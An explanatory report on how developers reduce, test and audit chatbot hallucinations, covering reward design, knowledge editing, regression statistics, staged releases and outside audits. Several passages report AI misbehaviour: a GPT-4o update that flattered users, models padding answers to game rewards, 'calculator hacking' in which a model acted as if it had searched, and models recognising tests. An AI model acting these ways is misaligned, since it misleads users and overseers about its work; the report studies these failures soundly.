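If the reward counts only the share of claims that are correct, a model can get a high reward by leaving facts out. One remedy is to reward coverage as well. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from precision, the share of the answer's claims that are true, and recall, the share of all relevant true facts that the answer includes. If a good answer about Curie should contain seven facts, an answer that correctly gives only her birthplace and birth year has 100 percent precision but 29 percent recall.

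Nobody can list every relevant fact for every question, so the method uses a checklist of facts that the original model could already state and that the researchers had verified. The checklist encourages the model to include these facts without pushing it to guess, and it avoids web searches during training. But it can't reward the model for adding a fact that the original model couldn't state. *From Refuse to Richness* instead uses a separate list of points for each question, written with a reference document when one is available.

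Chen and colleagues tried a simpler approach, adding a reward for the number of supported claims. With a small weight on this reward, the model gave 32.8 supported claims per answer instead of 29, and its precision fell by one point. With ten times the weight, it gave 44.2 supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 45.7 percent of the time. The model had gone back to adding facts that users hadn't asked for.

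### Training on users' approval

Collecting users' ratings takes less work than checking claims, but people can approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

In an account published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Because OpenAI made these changes at the same time, the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

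The complaints were mostly about flattery rather than invented facts, but a model that has learned to please users could also confirm their mistakes. If a user writes that Curie was the only person to win two Nobel Prizes, an answer that agrees may get a better rating than one that points out that Linus Pauling also won two. It is therefore safer to use ratings to find answers worth checking than to use them as a direct reward on factual questions.

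### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

None of the rewards above explicitly specifies when the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this omission is a flaw in current practice, and that models hallucinate partly because developers' scoring favours guessing.

Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that fits its training text well will hallucinate on at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the text. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate.

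Later training could teach the model to abstain on those birthdays, but most tests discourage it. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

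The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, so *p* must be greater than λ / (1 + λ). With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worthwhile. The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9.

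A developer could use this scoring as the reward for each claim in reinforcement learning. If the model is 60 percent confident that nobody but Curie has won two Nobel Prizes, and the penalty is 3, the claim has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6, so the model does better to leave it out.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to choose the threshold and state it in the question, so that the model knows how cautious to be. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t* / (1 − *t*). (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but the formula gives 3.)

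The penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks best. On AA-Omniscience in April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and about 37 percent incorrectly, while Claude Opus 4.7 answered roughly 45 percent correctly and about 20 percent incorrectly. GPT-5.5 leads if only correct answers count. With a penalty of 1, as in the Omniscience Index, Claude leads by about 25 to 20. With a penalty of 3, Claude scores about −15 and GPT-5.5 about −54, though GPT-5.5 might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated that penalty.

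Penalties may not solve the problem, because they work only if the model's confidence is accurate. Even a penalty of 9 wouldn't stop a model from answering if it were almost certain of an outdated fact. Training can also distort confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

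A penalty for wrong answers also makes a model withhold some correct ones. If a model is 70 percent confident on each of 100 questions, and that confidence is accurate, a penalty of 3 will make it abstain on all of them. This avoids 30 wrong answers but loses 70 correct ones. That may be appropriate for questions about drug doses but far too cautious for a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, which is difficult to build into a general test.

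The evidence that benchmarks are to blame is also indirect. Counting benchmarks shows that popular ones reward guessing, but not how many hallucinations in released models result from this. Developers can already penalise errors in their own training, whatever public tests reward, although their models may then rank lower on leaderboards. It's also unclear, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, how to apply the scoring to long answers, in which the model can hedge, omit a detail or be slightly wrong.

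Even so, the basic argument is sound. A developer that never rewards abstention shouldn't expect the model to abstain.

### Editing one fact

The methods described so far change how a model answers questions in general, so they may not correct a particular error. Knowledge editing tries to do that by calculating a small change to the weights that replaces one fact with another. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single fact tends to affect other facts too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) reports that fine-tuning a model called GPT-J in this way inserted every new fact, but the model then got nearly 90 percent of test questions about similar subjects wrong.

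An edit normally needs a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "OpenAI", "chief scientist" and "Jakub Pachocki". The false claim that Curie is the only double Nobel winner doesn't fit this form, because other people's prizes make it false. An engineer could instead look for a mistake about one of those people. If the model's answers credit Linus Pauling with one Nobel Prize, the engineer could change "one" to "two" and hope that the model also stops repeating the claim about Curie. If the model already credited Pauling with two prizes and still repeated the claim, there would be nothing to edit.

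Meng and colleagues called their method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one of the model's weight matrices as a lookup table that turns an input, the key, into an output, the value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the procedure, which for Pauling would work like this:

1. The engineer chooses a layer of the model. In the original experiments, edits worked best in the middle layers, at the point where the model processes the last part of the subject's name.
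2. The software runs a sentence about Pauling's prizes through the model and records the numbers that enter the chosen matrix at that point. These are the key.
3. It searches for a value that would make the model answer "two" if the matrix produced it.
4. It adds a correction to the matrix so that the key now produces the new value.

The correction has the form *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. For any other key *k*, it changes the output by *u* times the overlap between *v* and *k*. If another chemist's key overlaps with *v*, the edit will also change what the model writes about that chemist.

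MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer's matrix *W* as:

Δ = (*M* − *WK*) *K*ᵀ (*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

*K* contains the keys for the new facts and *M* the desired values, so *M* − *WK* is the gap between what the matrix should produce and what it produces now. *C* summarises the keys the model already uses, and a larger *C* makes the change smaller.

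Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with *W* and *K* equal to 1 and *M* equal to 3. If *C* is 1, the change is 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1, so the new output is 2, halfway to the target. If *C* is 0.1, the new output is about 2.8. MEMIT thus allows an imperfect edit to protect existing knowledge, whereas ROME requires the new value exactly, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains.

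Meng and colleagues reported that MEMIT could handle 100 times as many edits as other methods. But they found that they had to edit "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately. This suggests that an edit about Pauling is unlikely to correct a claim about Curie.

### Whether edits correct hallucinations

Many early tests of editing used questions that the model could already answer. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that one Llama model correctly answered between 37 and 61 percent of the questions in three popular test sets before any edit. They built HalluEditBench, a test set that contains only errors they had confirmed, with about 2,000 for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used it to compare seven editing methods.

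The researchers first asked each edited model the same question again. A fine-tuning method that had scored almost 100 percent on the older test sets corrected only about 60 percent of the errors in two of the models. MEMIT's scores also dropped. The two most successful methods leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores corrections in a separate memory, and in-context editing puts the correct fact in the prompt.

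Huang and colleagues then reworded the questions, reversed them or made them multiple-choice. Only in-context editing improved the scores much. The other methods improved them slightly or made them worse.

Other questions required the model to reason from the new fact. For example, after an edit changed who the model named as OpenAI's chief scientist, it had to say where the chief scientist was born. On these questions, most methods did worse than no edit, and in-context editing helped only marginally. An edit about Pauling would therefore probably not have corrected the claim about Curie.

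To look for side effects, the researchers asked for other facts about the same subject, such as the name of OpenAI's chief executive. In two of the three models, five of the seven methods changed more than 60 percent of these answers. The score didn't measure whether answers were correct, so some of the changes could have been improvements. But an engineer correcting one fact would not want others to change unpredictably.

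With in-context editing, the model often dropped the corrected answer when a user insisted it was wrong. Facts edited with ROME or MEMIT held up better in two of the models. But supplying the correct fact in the prompt still worked better than changing the weights on most of the tests, so these results favour the quicker repairs outside the weights.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust the early results. Many researchers had tested edits with "teacher forcing", in which the model predicts each word of an answer after being given the correct words before it. If the model gets a word wrong, the software replaces it with the correct one before the model continues. Researchers also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid whatever the model would have written next. For example, one edited model correctly answered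 "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

When Yang and colleagues let the models write complete answers, single edits to one Llama model succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. The average includes two methods that did very badly. ROME, MEMIT and a form of fine-tuning corrected between 55 and 61 percent of the errors, which is still far from reliable.

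GRACE scored highest in HalluEditBench's first test, which repeated the question used for the edit. It succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time when Yang and colleagues added task instructions and let the model stop generating on its own. A correction that works only for one exact wording is of little use in a public chatbot.

More recent work has begun to address this criticism. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats answers the model writes without help as a core test.

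### What happens after many edits

A public product would need many corrections over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when engineers edit a model repeatedly, it forgets earlier edits, and new ones increasingly affect unrelated facts. Models edited with MEMIT forgot only about a third as many edits as those edited with ROME, but MEMIT's effect on neighbouring facts also grew steadily.

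Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits, one after another, to each of three models. After the last edit, ROME and MEMIT had corrected at most 0.2 percent of the errors, and the average for all the methods was about 9 percent. Fine-tuning corrected the most, between 23 and 53 percent, but the models then answered most unrelated questions incorrectly. MEMIT worked better when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but no method corrected more than 30 percent this way. Whenever a developer had new corrections to make, it could apply the complete list to the original model, but most of the corrections would still fail.

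Editing may also cause damage that the usual tests miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, then asked it about facts he had not edited. With each question he supplied three competing documents: one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading.

The unedited model answered 59 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 45 percent after editing with MEMIT and 47 percent after a gentle form of fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. Random changes of a similar size to the weights caused much less harm on a related measure of how well the model judged documents, which suggests that editing itself caused the problem.

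If the result holds for larger models, editing could interfere with web search, one of the best ways to fix outdated knowledge. A chatbot that searches the web has to decide which pages to believe, and an edited model may be worse at this. The evidence is limited, since it comes from a preprint by a single researcher and a test with an unusually high number of bad documents. The gently fine-tuned model had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

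Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and editing method he tried lowered the model's MMLU score to chance. Those edits still scored 100 percent on the standard test of whether they had worked. Anyone who edits a model therefore needs to test its general abilities as well as the edited facts.

Newer methods may do better. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that after 1,000 edits with its method, Llama 3 still gave the new answer in 94 percent of tests, and in 85 percent when the question was reworded, without affecting unrelated facts. These results are much better than those Yang and colleagues found for older methods, but the tests differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

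None of these studies describes a developer using knowledge editing on a model in public use. The experiments used small, downloadable models, and the results might differ for the much larger ones behind popular chatbots. OpenAI says it cannot yet remove specific personal information from a model's weights, which suggests that it doesn't consider such methods ready.

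## Testing a fix before and after release

A fix can correct a model's answer to the question that exposed an error and still make the model worse overall. Anand's edited models passed the standard test of whether an edit had worked, yet some scored no better than chance on general knowledge. Engineers therefore need to test a repaired model on much more than the original question before they release it, and to test it again once people are using it.

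### Tests before release

Once the engineers have a fix for the chatbot that wrongly told users a museum was free on Sundays, they can run six kinds of test.

| Test | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the failed case | "Is the museum free on Sundays?" | The fix doesn't work |
| Reword the question | "What does it cost to get in this Sunday?" | The fix depends on the wording |
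| Ask about related facts | The Sunday cost for a family of four; the opening hours | The model can't use the correction, or the fix has changed other facts |
| Try held-out cases | Prices at museums the engineers ignored while working on the fix | The fix covers only the known errors |
| Test other abilities | Translation, arithmetic, programming | The fix has damaged something unrelated |
| Ask questions the old model answered correctly | The price on a Saturday | The model has lost a fact or now abstains too often |

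Ten correct answers in a row to the original question don't prove that the fix worked, because a model that is still wrong 20 percent of the time would get all ten right about one time in nine.

Excess abstention is easy to overlook because it lowers the error rate. Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 150 wrong and abstains on 50. The repaired model answers 700 correctly, gets 90 wrong and abstains on 210. It makes 60 fewer errors but also gives 100 fewer correct answers. Engineers should count correct answers, errors and abstentions separately.

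An update made for another purpose can also affect factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which concerns sensitive conversations, compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52 percent. These changes are small and may be partly due to chance, but they are the kind that regression tests are meant to catch.

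### Comparing two models on the same questions

Some questions are hard for every model. If the old and new models answer different questions, one of them may get more of the hard ones by luck, so engineers give both models the same set. Suppose the models answer 1,000 prompts and a grader marks each answer as correct or wrong:

| | New model correct | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model correct** | 860 | 30 |
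| **Old model wrong** | 60 | 50 |

The old model was wrong on 110 prompts and the new one on 80. On 910 prompts the models had the same result, so those prompts don't show which is better. McNemar's test, a standard statistical method for paired results, uses only the other 90. If the models were equally good, each of these prompts would be as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. In fact 60 favour the new model and 30 favour the old one. The test statistic is:

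(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2 percent of the time, below the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. If each model had the same error rate but was tested on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the probability would be about 2 percent, so testing both models on the same prompts makes the evidence considerably stronger.

When the models differ on only a few prompts, the formula becomes unreliable, so engineers use an exact version of the test that calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. If six prompts favoured the new model and one favoured the old, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance would be 12.5 percent, so the result would be weak evidence of a real difference.

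OpenAI used the exact test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on disallowed content, though it doesn't mention using it for hallucinations. On prompts about sexual content, the share of acceptable answers fell from 85.7 to 80.6 percent, a statistically significant drop. On prompts about hate, it fell further, from 90.4 to 82.7 percent, but not significantly, probably because there were fewer prompts. OpenAI describes the models as "comparable" in categories without a significant change, which is too generous because a test with few prompts can easily miss a real decline.

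Engineers should also read the 30 answers that only the new model got wrong. If 20 of them gave a wrong drug dose, releasing the model could be a mistake even though it makes fewer errors overall. Some of the 30 will be due to chance. Running the old model twice on the same questions shows roughly how many answers to expect to change this way.

McNemar's test works for whole answers but not for individual claims, because two models rarely make the same list of claims. Engineers can instead count the wrong claims in each model's answer to each prompt and analyse the differences. Both methods need a grader that is about equally reliable for both models.

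### The flagged error and any other error

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures for conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors: whether the new answer contains any error, and whether it repeats the error the user flagged.

Suppose a user flags the claim that Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes. The new model correctly writes that she is the only person to have won in two different sciences, but it gives her year of death as 1943 instead of 1934. It avoids the flagged error, but its answer still contains a different one.

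A narrow repair can reduce the flagged error much more than it reduces errors overall. For example, in 100 flagged conversations, the old model might repeat the flagged error 60 times and make only other errors 20 times. A fix removes the flagged error from 50 of the 60 answers, but 30 of those 50 contain another mistake. Repeated errors fall from 60 to 10, or by 83 percent, while answers with any error fall from 80 to 60, or by 25 percent.

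A correct answer should rarely seem to repeat a reported error, but it can if the user who reported the error was mistaken. For example, if a user flags a correct date, a model that gives the same date again will seem to have repeated an error. Developers therefore need to check each complaint before they use it as a test.

OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model for paying ChatGPT users, and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that users had flagged. The improvement was greatest at settings where the models answer quickly with little reasoning. The company reports similar results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Improvement on both measures suggests that OpenAI did more than correct the flagged errors.

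### Why old failures favour a new model

Testing on flagged conversations also tends to favour a new model, because those conversations were selected for the old model's failures. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts and each fails on 100, with 50 of those prompts in common. On the 100 prompts the old model failed, the new model fails only 50, even though both models have the same overall failure rate.

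| Prompts in the test | First model's failures | Second model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| The 100 that the first model failed | 100 | 50 |
| The 100 that the second model failed | 50 | 100 |

The second model appears to halve the errors when tested on the first model's failures, and the first appears to do the same when tested on the second's. A significance test won't reveal the problem. In the set built from the first model's failures, the models differ on 50 prompts, and the second model is right on all 50. By McNemar's test, the probability of such a split by chance is less than one in a trillion. The split arises because the prompts were chosen from the first model's failures, not because the second model is better.

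OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It used attacks developed against earlier GPT models, and notes that those models' lower scores are "expected" and don't represent their performance in real use.

A developer can reduce the bias by rerunning the old model on the flagged prompts instead of assuming that it would fail on all of them again. Suppose the old model always fails on 60 prompts and fails half the time on another 80. In one run it fails on about 100 prompts, the 60 plus about 40 of the 80. If the developer reruns those 100, the old model fails on the same 60 but on only about 20 of the other 40, for a total of about 80. If the new model fails on 50 of the 100, it now appears to make 37.5 percent fewer errors than the old model instead of 50 percent fewer.

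Rerunning removes the part of the bias that comes from the first model's chance failures, but not the part that comes from choosing prompts that are unusually hard for that model. It would make no difference if the model failed on the same prompts every time, and it would remove the whole bias if both models had the same chance of failing on each prompt.

A fresh random sample removes the bias because neither model's failures determine which prompts enter it. In the example, both models would fail on about 10 percent. A fresh batch of complaints about the old model would have the same bias as the first batch. Because random samples contain few errors, one compromise is to run both models on a large random sample and then study every prompt on which at least one of them failed. In the example, that gives 150 prompts, and each model fails on 100 of them.

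### Keeping test cases out of training

Before starting a repair, developers should set aside some of the failures and use them only for testing, because training on the test cases would make the comparison even less fair.

Developers should divide the cases into training and held-out sets by fact instead of by conversation. If 40 people flagged the same museum price and the developer trained on 30 of those conversations, the other ten would mostly test whether the model had memorised the price. Reworded versions of a training question don't belong in the held-out set either, although they are useful for checking whether a correction works with different wording.

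A held-out set also becomes less trustworthy with repeated use. Suppose engineers test 20 versions of a repair on the same 500 prompts, and every version has a true error rate of 10 percent. If the versions' errors were independent, the lowest measured error rate would typically be about 7.5 percent. Real versions share many errors, so the gap would usually be smaller, but picking the version with the best result still makes the repair look better than it is. The engineers can avoid this by testing the chosen version on a final set of new prompts.

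Half the prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. A high score on those prompts is better evidence that the model has learned to resist attacks in general. After it finished training Astra, OpenAI also wrote several tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. It mentions no similar safeguard in its description of the hallucination tests.

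Test cases can also leak without anyone choosing to train on them. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, uses known software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI believes models may have encountered some of them in training. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7 percent on ExploitBench but 5.5 percent on an internal version with recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The newer tasks may also be harder, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Chatbots with web search can also look up published answers to factual questions, as several probably did with Full Fact's articles.

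### Replaying conversations and releasing in stages

Before release, a developer can replay recent conversations through the new model, as OpenAI did to forecast misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at results from live use. They then measured live traffic with the same graders, so they could see where the forecasts had failed.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the replay software and the live product caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

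Replays could have the same trouble when used to test for hallucinations. When engineers replay a March question in May, the new model may find different web pages, so it might answer correctly only because someone has since corrected a page. Engineers can save the original pages and give them to both models, but then they aren't testing the new model's searches.

Replays have an advantage over artificial tests because models recognise replays as tests less often. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from artificial tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of replayed conversations. If a model checks its facts more carefully when it recognises a test, artificial questions will understate its errors. Williams and colleagues did not study factual errors, so whether this happens with hallucinations is an open question.

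After these tests, the developer can release the new model to a small share of users, perhaps 1 percent, while everyone else keeps the old one. It should choose these users at random and compare the two groups over the same days. Otherwise, a change in the news or in what people ask could look like an effect of the new model. If something goes badly wrong, the developer can return everyone to the old model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

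A small release can reveal a serious failure quickly, but detecting a modest improvement requires checking many answers. Suppose the old model makes an error in 2.5 percent of its answers and the new one in 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need to check about 14,000 answers from each model. If the new model halved the error rate, about 1,800 from each would be enough.

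The developer also has to check that the test measures accuracy. Between 1 and 14 November 2025, xAI moved a growing share of Grok's users to early versions of Grok 4.1 without announcing it. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new model's answer was preferred 64.78 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a well-written false answer can be preferred to a dull but accurate one.

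Results from tests before release and from live use can differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for the models it introduced to ChatGPT in August, reports a test of long conversations about self-harm with simulated users, in which the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7 percent for the previous model to 90.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments and released the model. The simulated conversations may have been unrealistically difficult, or the experiments may have included too few conversations of this kind to reveal a problem. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference.

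Once everyone has the new model, the developer needs another random sample of live traffic, because people may ask an improved model new kinds of questions that the replay could not have included.

### What developers report

OpenAI and xAI have both announced large reductions in hallucinations. The figures below are the developers' own measurements.

| New model | Compared with | Questions | Reported result |
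|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | Sampled from live traffic | Hallucination rate reportedly down from 12.09% to 4.22% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three of OpenAI's sets | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
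| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Error rates over 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Factuality-heavy and user-flagged | Error rates roughly 30% lower |

The percentages for GPT-5.5 Instant come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026). For the August models, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that high-stakes answers with at least one factual error were 68 percent less common with Sol and 62 percent less common with Luna, the model for free users. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* notes that nobody has independently verified those two figures.

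Most of these are relative reductions, which don't show how many errors remain. A 60 percent reduction could mean that the error rate fell from 20 to 8 percent or from 2 to 0.8 percent. The size of the reduction also depends on which model is used for comparison. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, and its safety tables list those updates separately, but it describes the factual improvement only as a gain over "GPT-5.5 Instant". If that means the original version, the August models may be a smaller improvement over the version people were using the day before their release.

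Shorter answers can explain only a small part of Sol's improvement. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, Sol's answers were about 21 percent shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If Sol's high-stakes answers contained 21 percent fewer claims, and each claim had the same risk of error, the share of answers with an error would fall by at most 21 percent, far less than the 68 percent drop.

The selection effect is probably not the main explanation either, because it should produce the largest improvement on the user-flagged set. GPT-5.5 Instant improved less on that set than on high-stakes questions, and Sol improved by about the same amount on all three sets. However, all three are challenge sets, and OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures guided its choice of prompts, so some bias could affect all of them.

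Grok's figures come from a stratified sample of real questions, so they are less likely to favour the new model in this way. xAI tested both models with web search on and extended reasoning off. But it had trained Grok 4.1 specifically to hallucinate less on information-seeking questions, and doesn't say whether it kept the test questions out of training.

An update can make a model less accurate. In late October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, by then the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna. Its length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on a harder set of health questions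 from 27.2 to 22.8.

The average answer in the health tests was about 12 percent shorter. If the risk of error per claim had stayed the same, fewer answers should have contained an error, so brevity alone doesn't explain the higher error rates. OpenAI published the results on the day of the update, so it released the new version knowing that it made more factual errors in testing than the one it replaced.

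## How outsiders audit a released model

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot questions and check its answers, but designing a test whose results apply beyond those answers is harder. Four published audits show the main design choices.

The largest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated answers to news questions. The BBC led it with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Tiller and colleagues audited health answers in a study published in the medical journal BMJ Open in April 2026. For the benchmark described earlier, Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu tested the small language model that Apple builds into its devices.

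### Choosing the product

An outsider first has to choose between the consumer app and the developer interface, or API. The app gives the answers the public sees, but someone usually has to enter each question by hand, and the account's earlier chats may affect the answers. With the API, an auditor can use software to send thousands of questions with fixed settings, and can often specify the model. But the API's answers may differ from the app's, and OpenAI objected to Full Fact's earlier trial for this reason.

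How an auditor accesses a model depends on whose experience the auditor wants to measure. The EBU study used the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on default settings, because most people probably use those. Pandey and colleagues wanted to know what an app developer gets from Apple, so they used Apple's developer interface. They note that Apple's published test results describe specialised versions of the model that outside developers can't use. Their results therefore apply to other companies' apps, and they don't dispute Apple's figures.

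Two products from one company can also give different answers. *Can you trust AI*, a test by the British consumer group Which?, found that Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot performed differently on the same questions. Their overall scores were nearly identical, at 70 and 69 percent according to TechRound, so comparing only those scores would have missed the differences.

Auditors can change the product's behaviour without touching its settings. Many of the broadcasters in the EBU study normally block AI companies from reading their websites, but lifted the blocks while collecting answers. This gave the assistants better access to good sources than usual, which may have made them look more accurate than they normally are.

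### Writing questions with agreed answers

Auditors should agree on the correct answer to each question before they read the chatbots' replies. In one question, Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers receive. The correct answer was £9.95 a week, so a reply is wrong if it gives the outdated £8.86 as the current rate, but not if it mentions £8.86 as the old rate.

Auditors sometimes have to decide what counts as a correct answer, even to a simple question. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact asked chatbots when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots gave that answer on some days and 2022 on others. Someone thinking only of the men's team would have expected 1966. The EBU study included the question "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which has no single correct answer. Experts have to judge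 whether the reply gets its facts right and makes clear whose opinions it reports.

The auditor also has to decide how hard the questions should be. The EBU study used 30 core questions based on what audiences had searched for. The organisers picked the questions that the most broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. The results varied widely from question to question. Excluding problems with sources, journalists found significant problems in 9 percent of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The overall rate would have been lower with more questions like the World Cup one.

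Other auditors choose questions that are likely to cause failures. Tiller and colleagues wrote ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) describes their approach as "adversarial-like", with prompts designed to strain the models. NewsGuard starts from a known falsehood. In one case described by Euronews (2025), it asked chatbots about a fabricated report that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and six of them repeated the claim as fact.

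Pandey and colleagues wrote 110 questions with false premises, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. They added 150 ordinary questions as controls, to expose any model that did well just by refusing everything. Apple's model declined to answer only one of the controls.

### Asking, recording and repeating

A chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones, so auditors should ask each question in a new conversation. The broadcasters in the EBU study did this, and saved the text of every answer, its links and where the links appeared. An auditor should also record the date, country, subscription plan, settings and any model name the product displays, and save copies of the linked pages in case they change. Asking from several accounts helps show whether an answer depends on one person's history.

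Repeating questions on different days can reveal errors that come and go. A one-day audit can easily miss such an error or, if it catches one, make an occasional mistake look permanent.

Full Fact's design could have produced up to 7,700 answers (22 questions × 5 chatbots × 70 days). Repeating the questions gives good evidence of how consistent each chatbot's answers were over time, but adding more days would not show how the chatbots answer other questions.

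In the EBU study, broadcasters put each core question to each assistant up to 23 times, once per broadcaster and twice for Finland's Yle, which tested in both Finnish and Swedish. But most broadcasters used different languages from one another, and each told the assistant to use that broadcaster's own news where possible. If Gemini was right for one broadcaster and wrong for another, the cause could be the language, the instruction or chance.

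### Rating the answers

Experts should rate the answers without knowing which product wrote them. The 271 journalists who rated answers in the EBU study did not see the assistants' names. They were also told to judge each answer by the facts on the day it was written, so that later news would not make a correct answer count as an error.

Hiding the assistants' names prevents a journalist from favouring one, but the journalist could still be too hard on all of them. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and at the time of the study the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce their laws on digital services and information integrity (EBU, 2025). To guard against unfair ratings, project teams checked that each significant problem had clear evidence. The published method doesn't describe a similar search for factual errors that the journalists missed, so the check was better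 at removing false alarms than at finding overlooked errors.

At least two experts should rate some of the same answers independently, so that the auditor can measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who rarely find errors will agree on most answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

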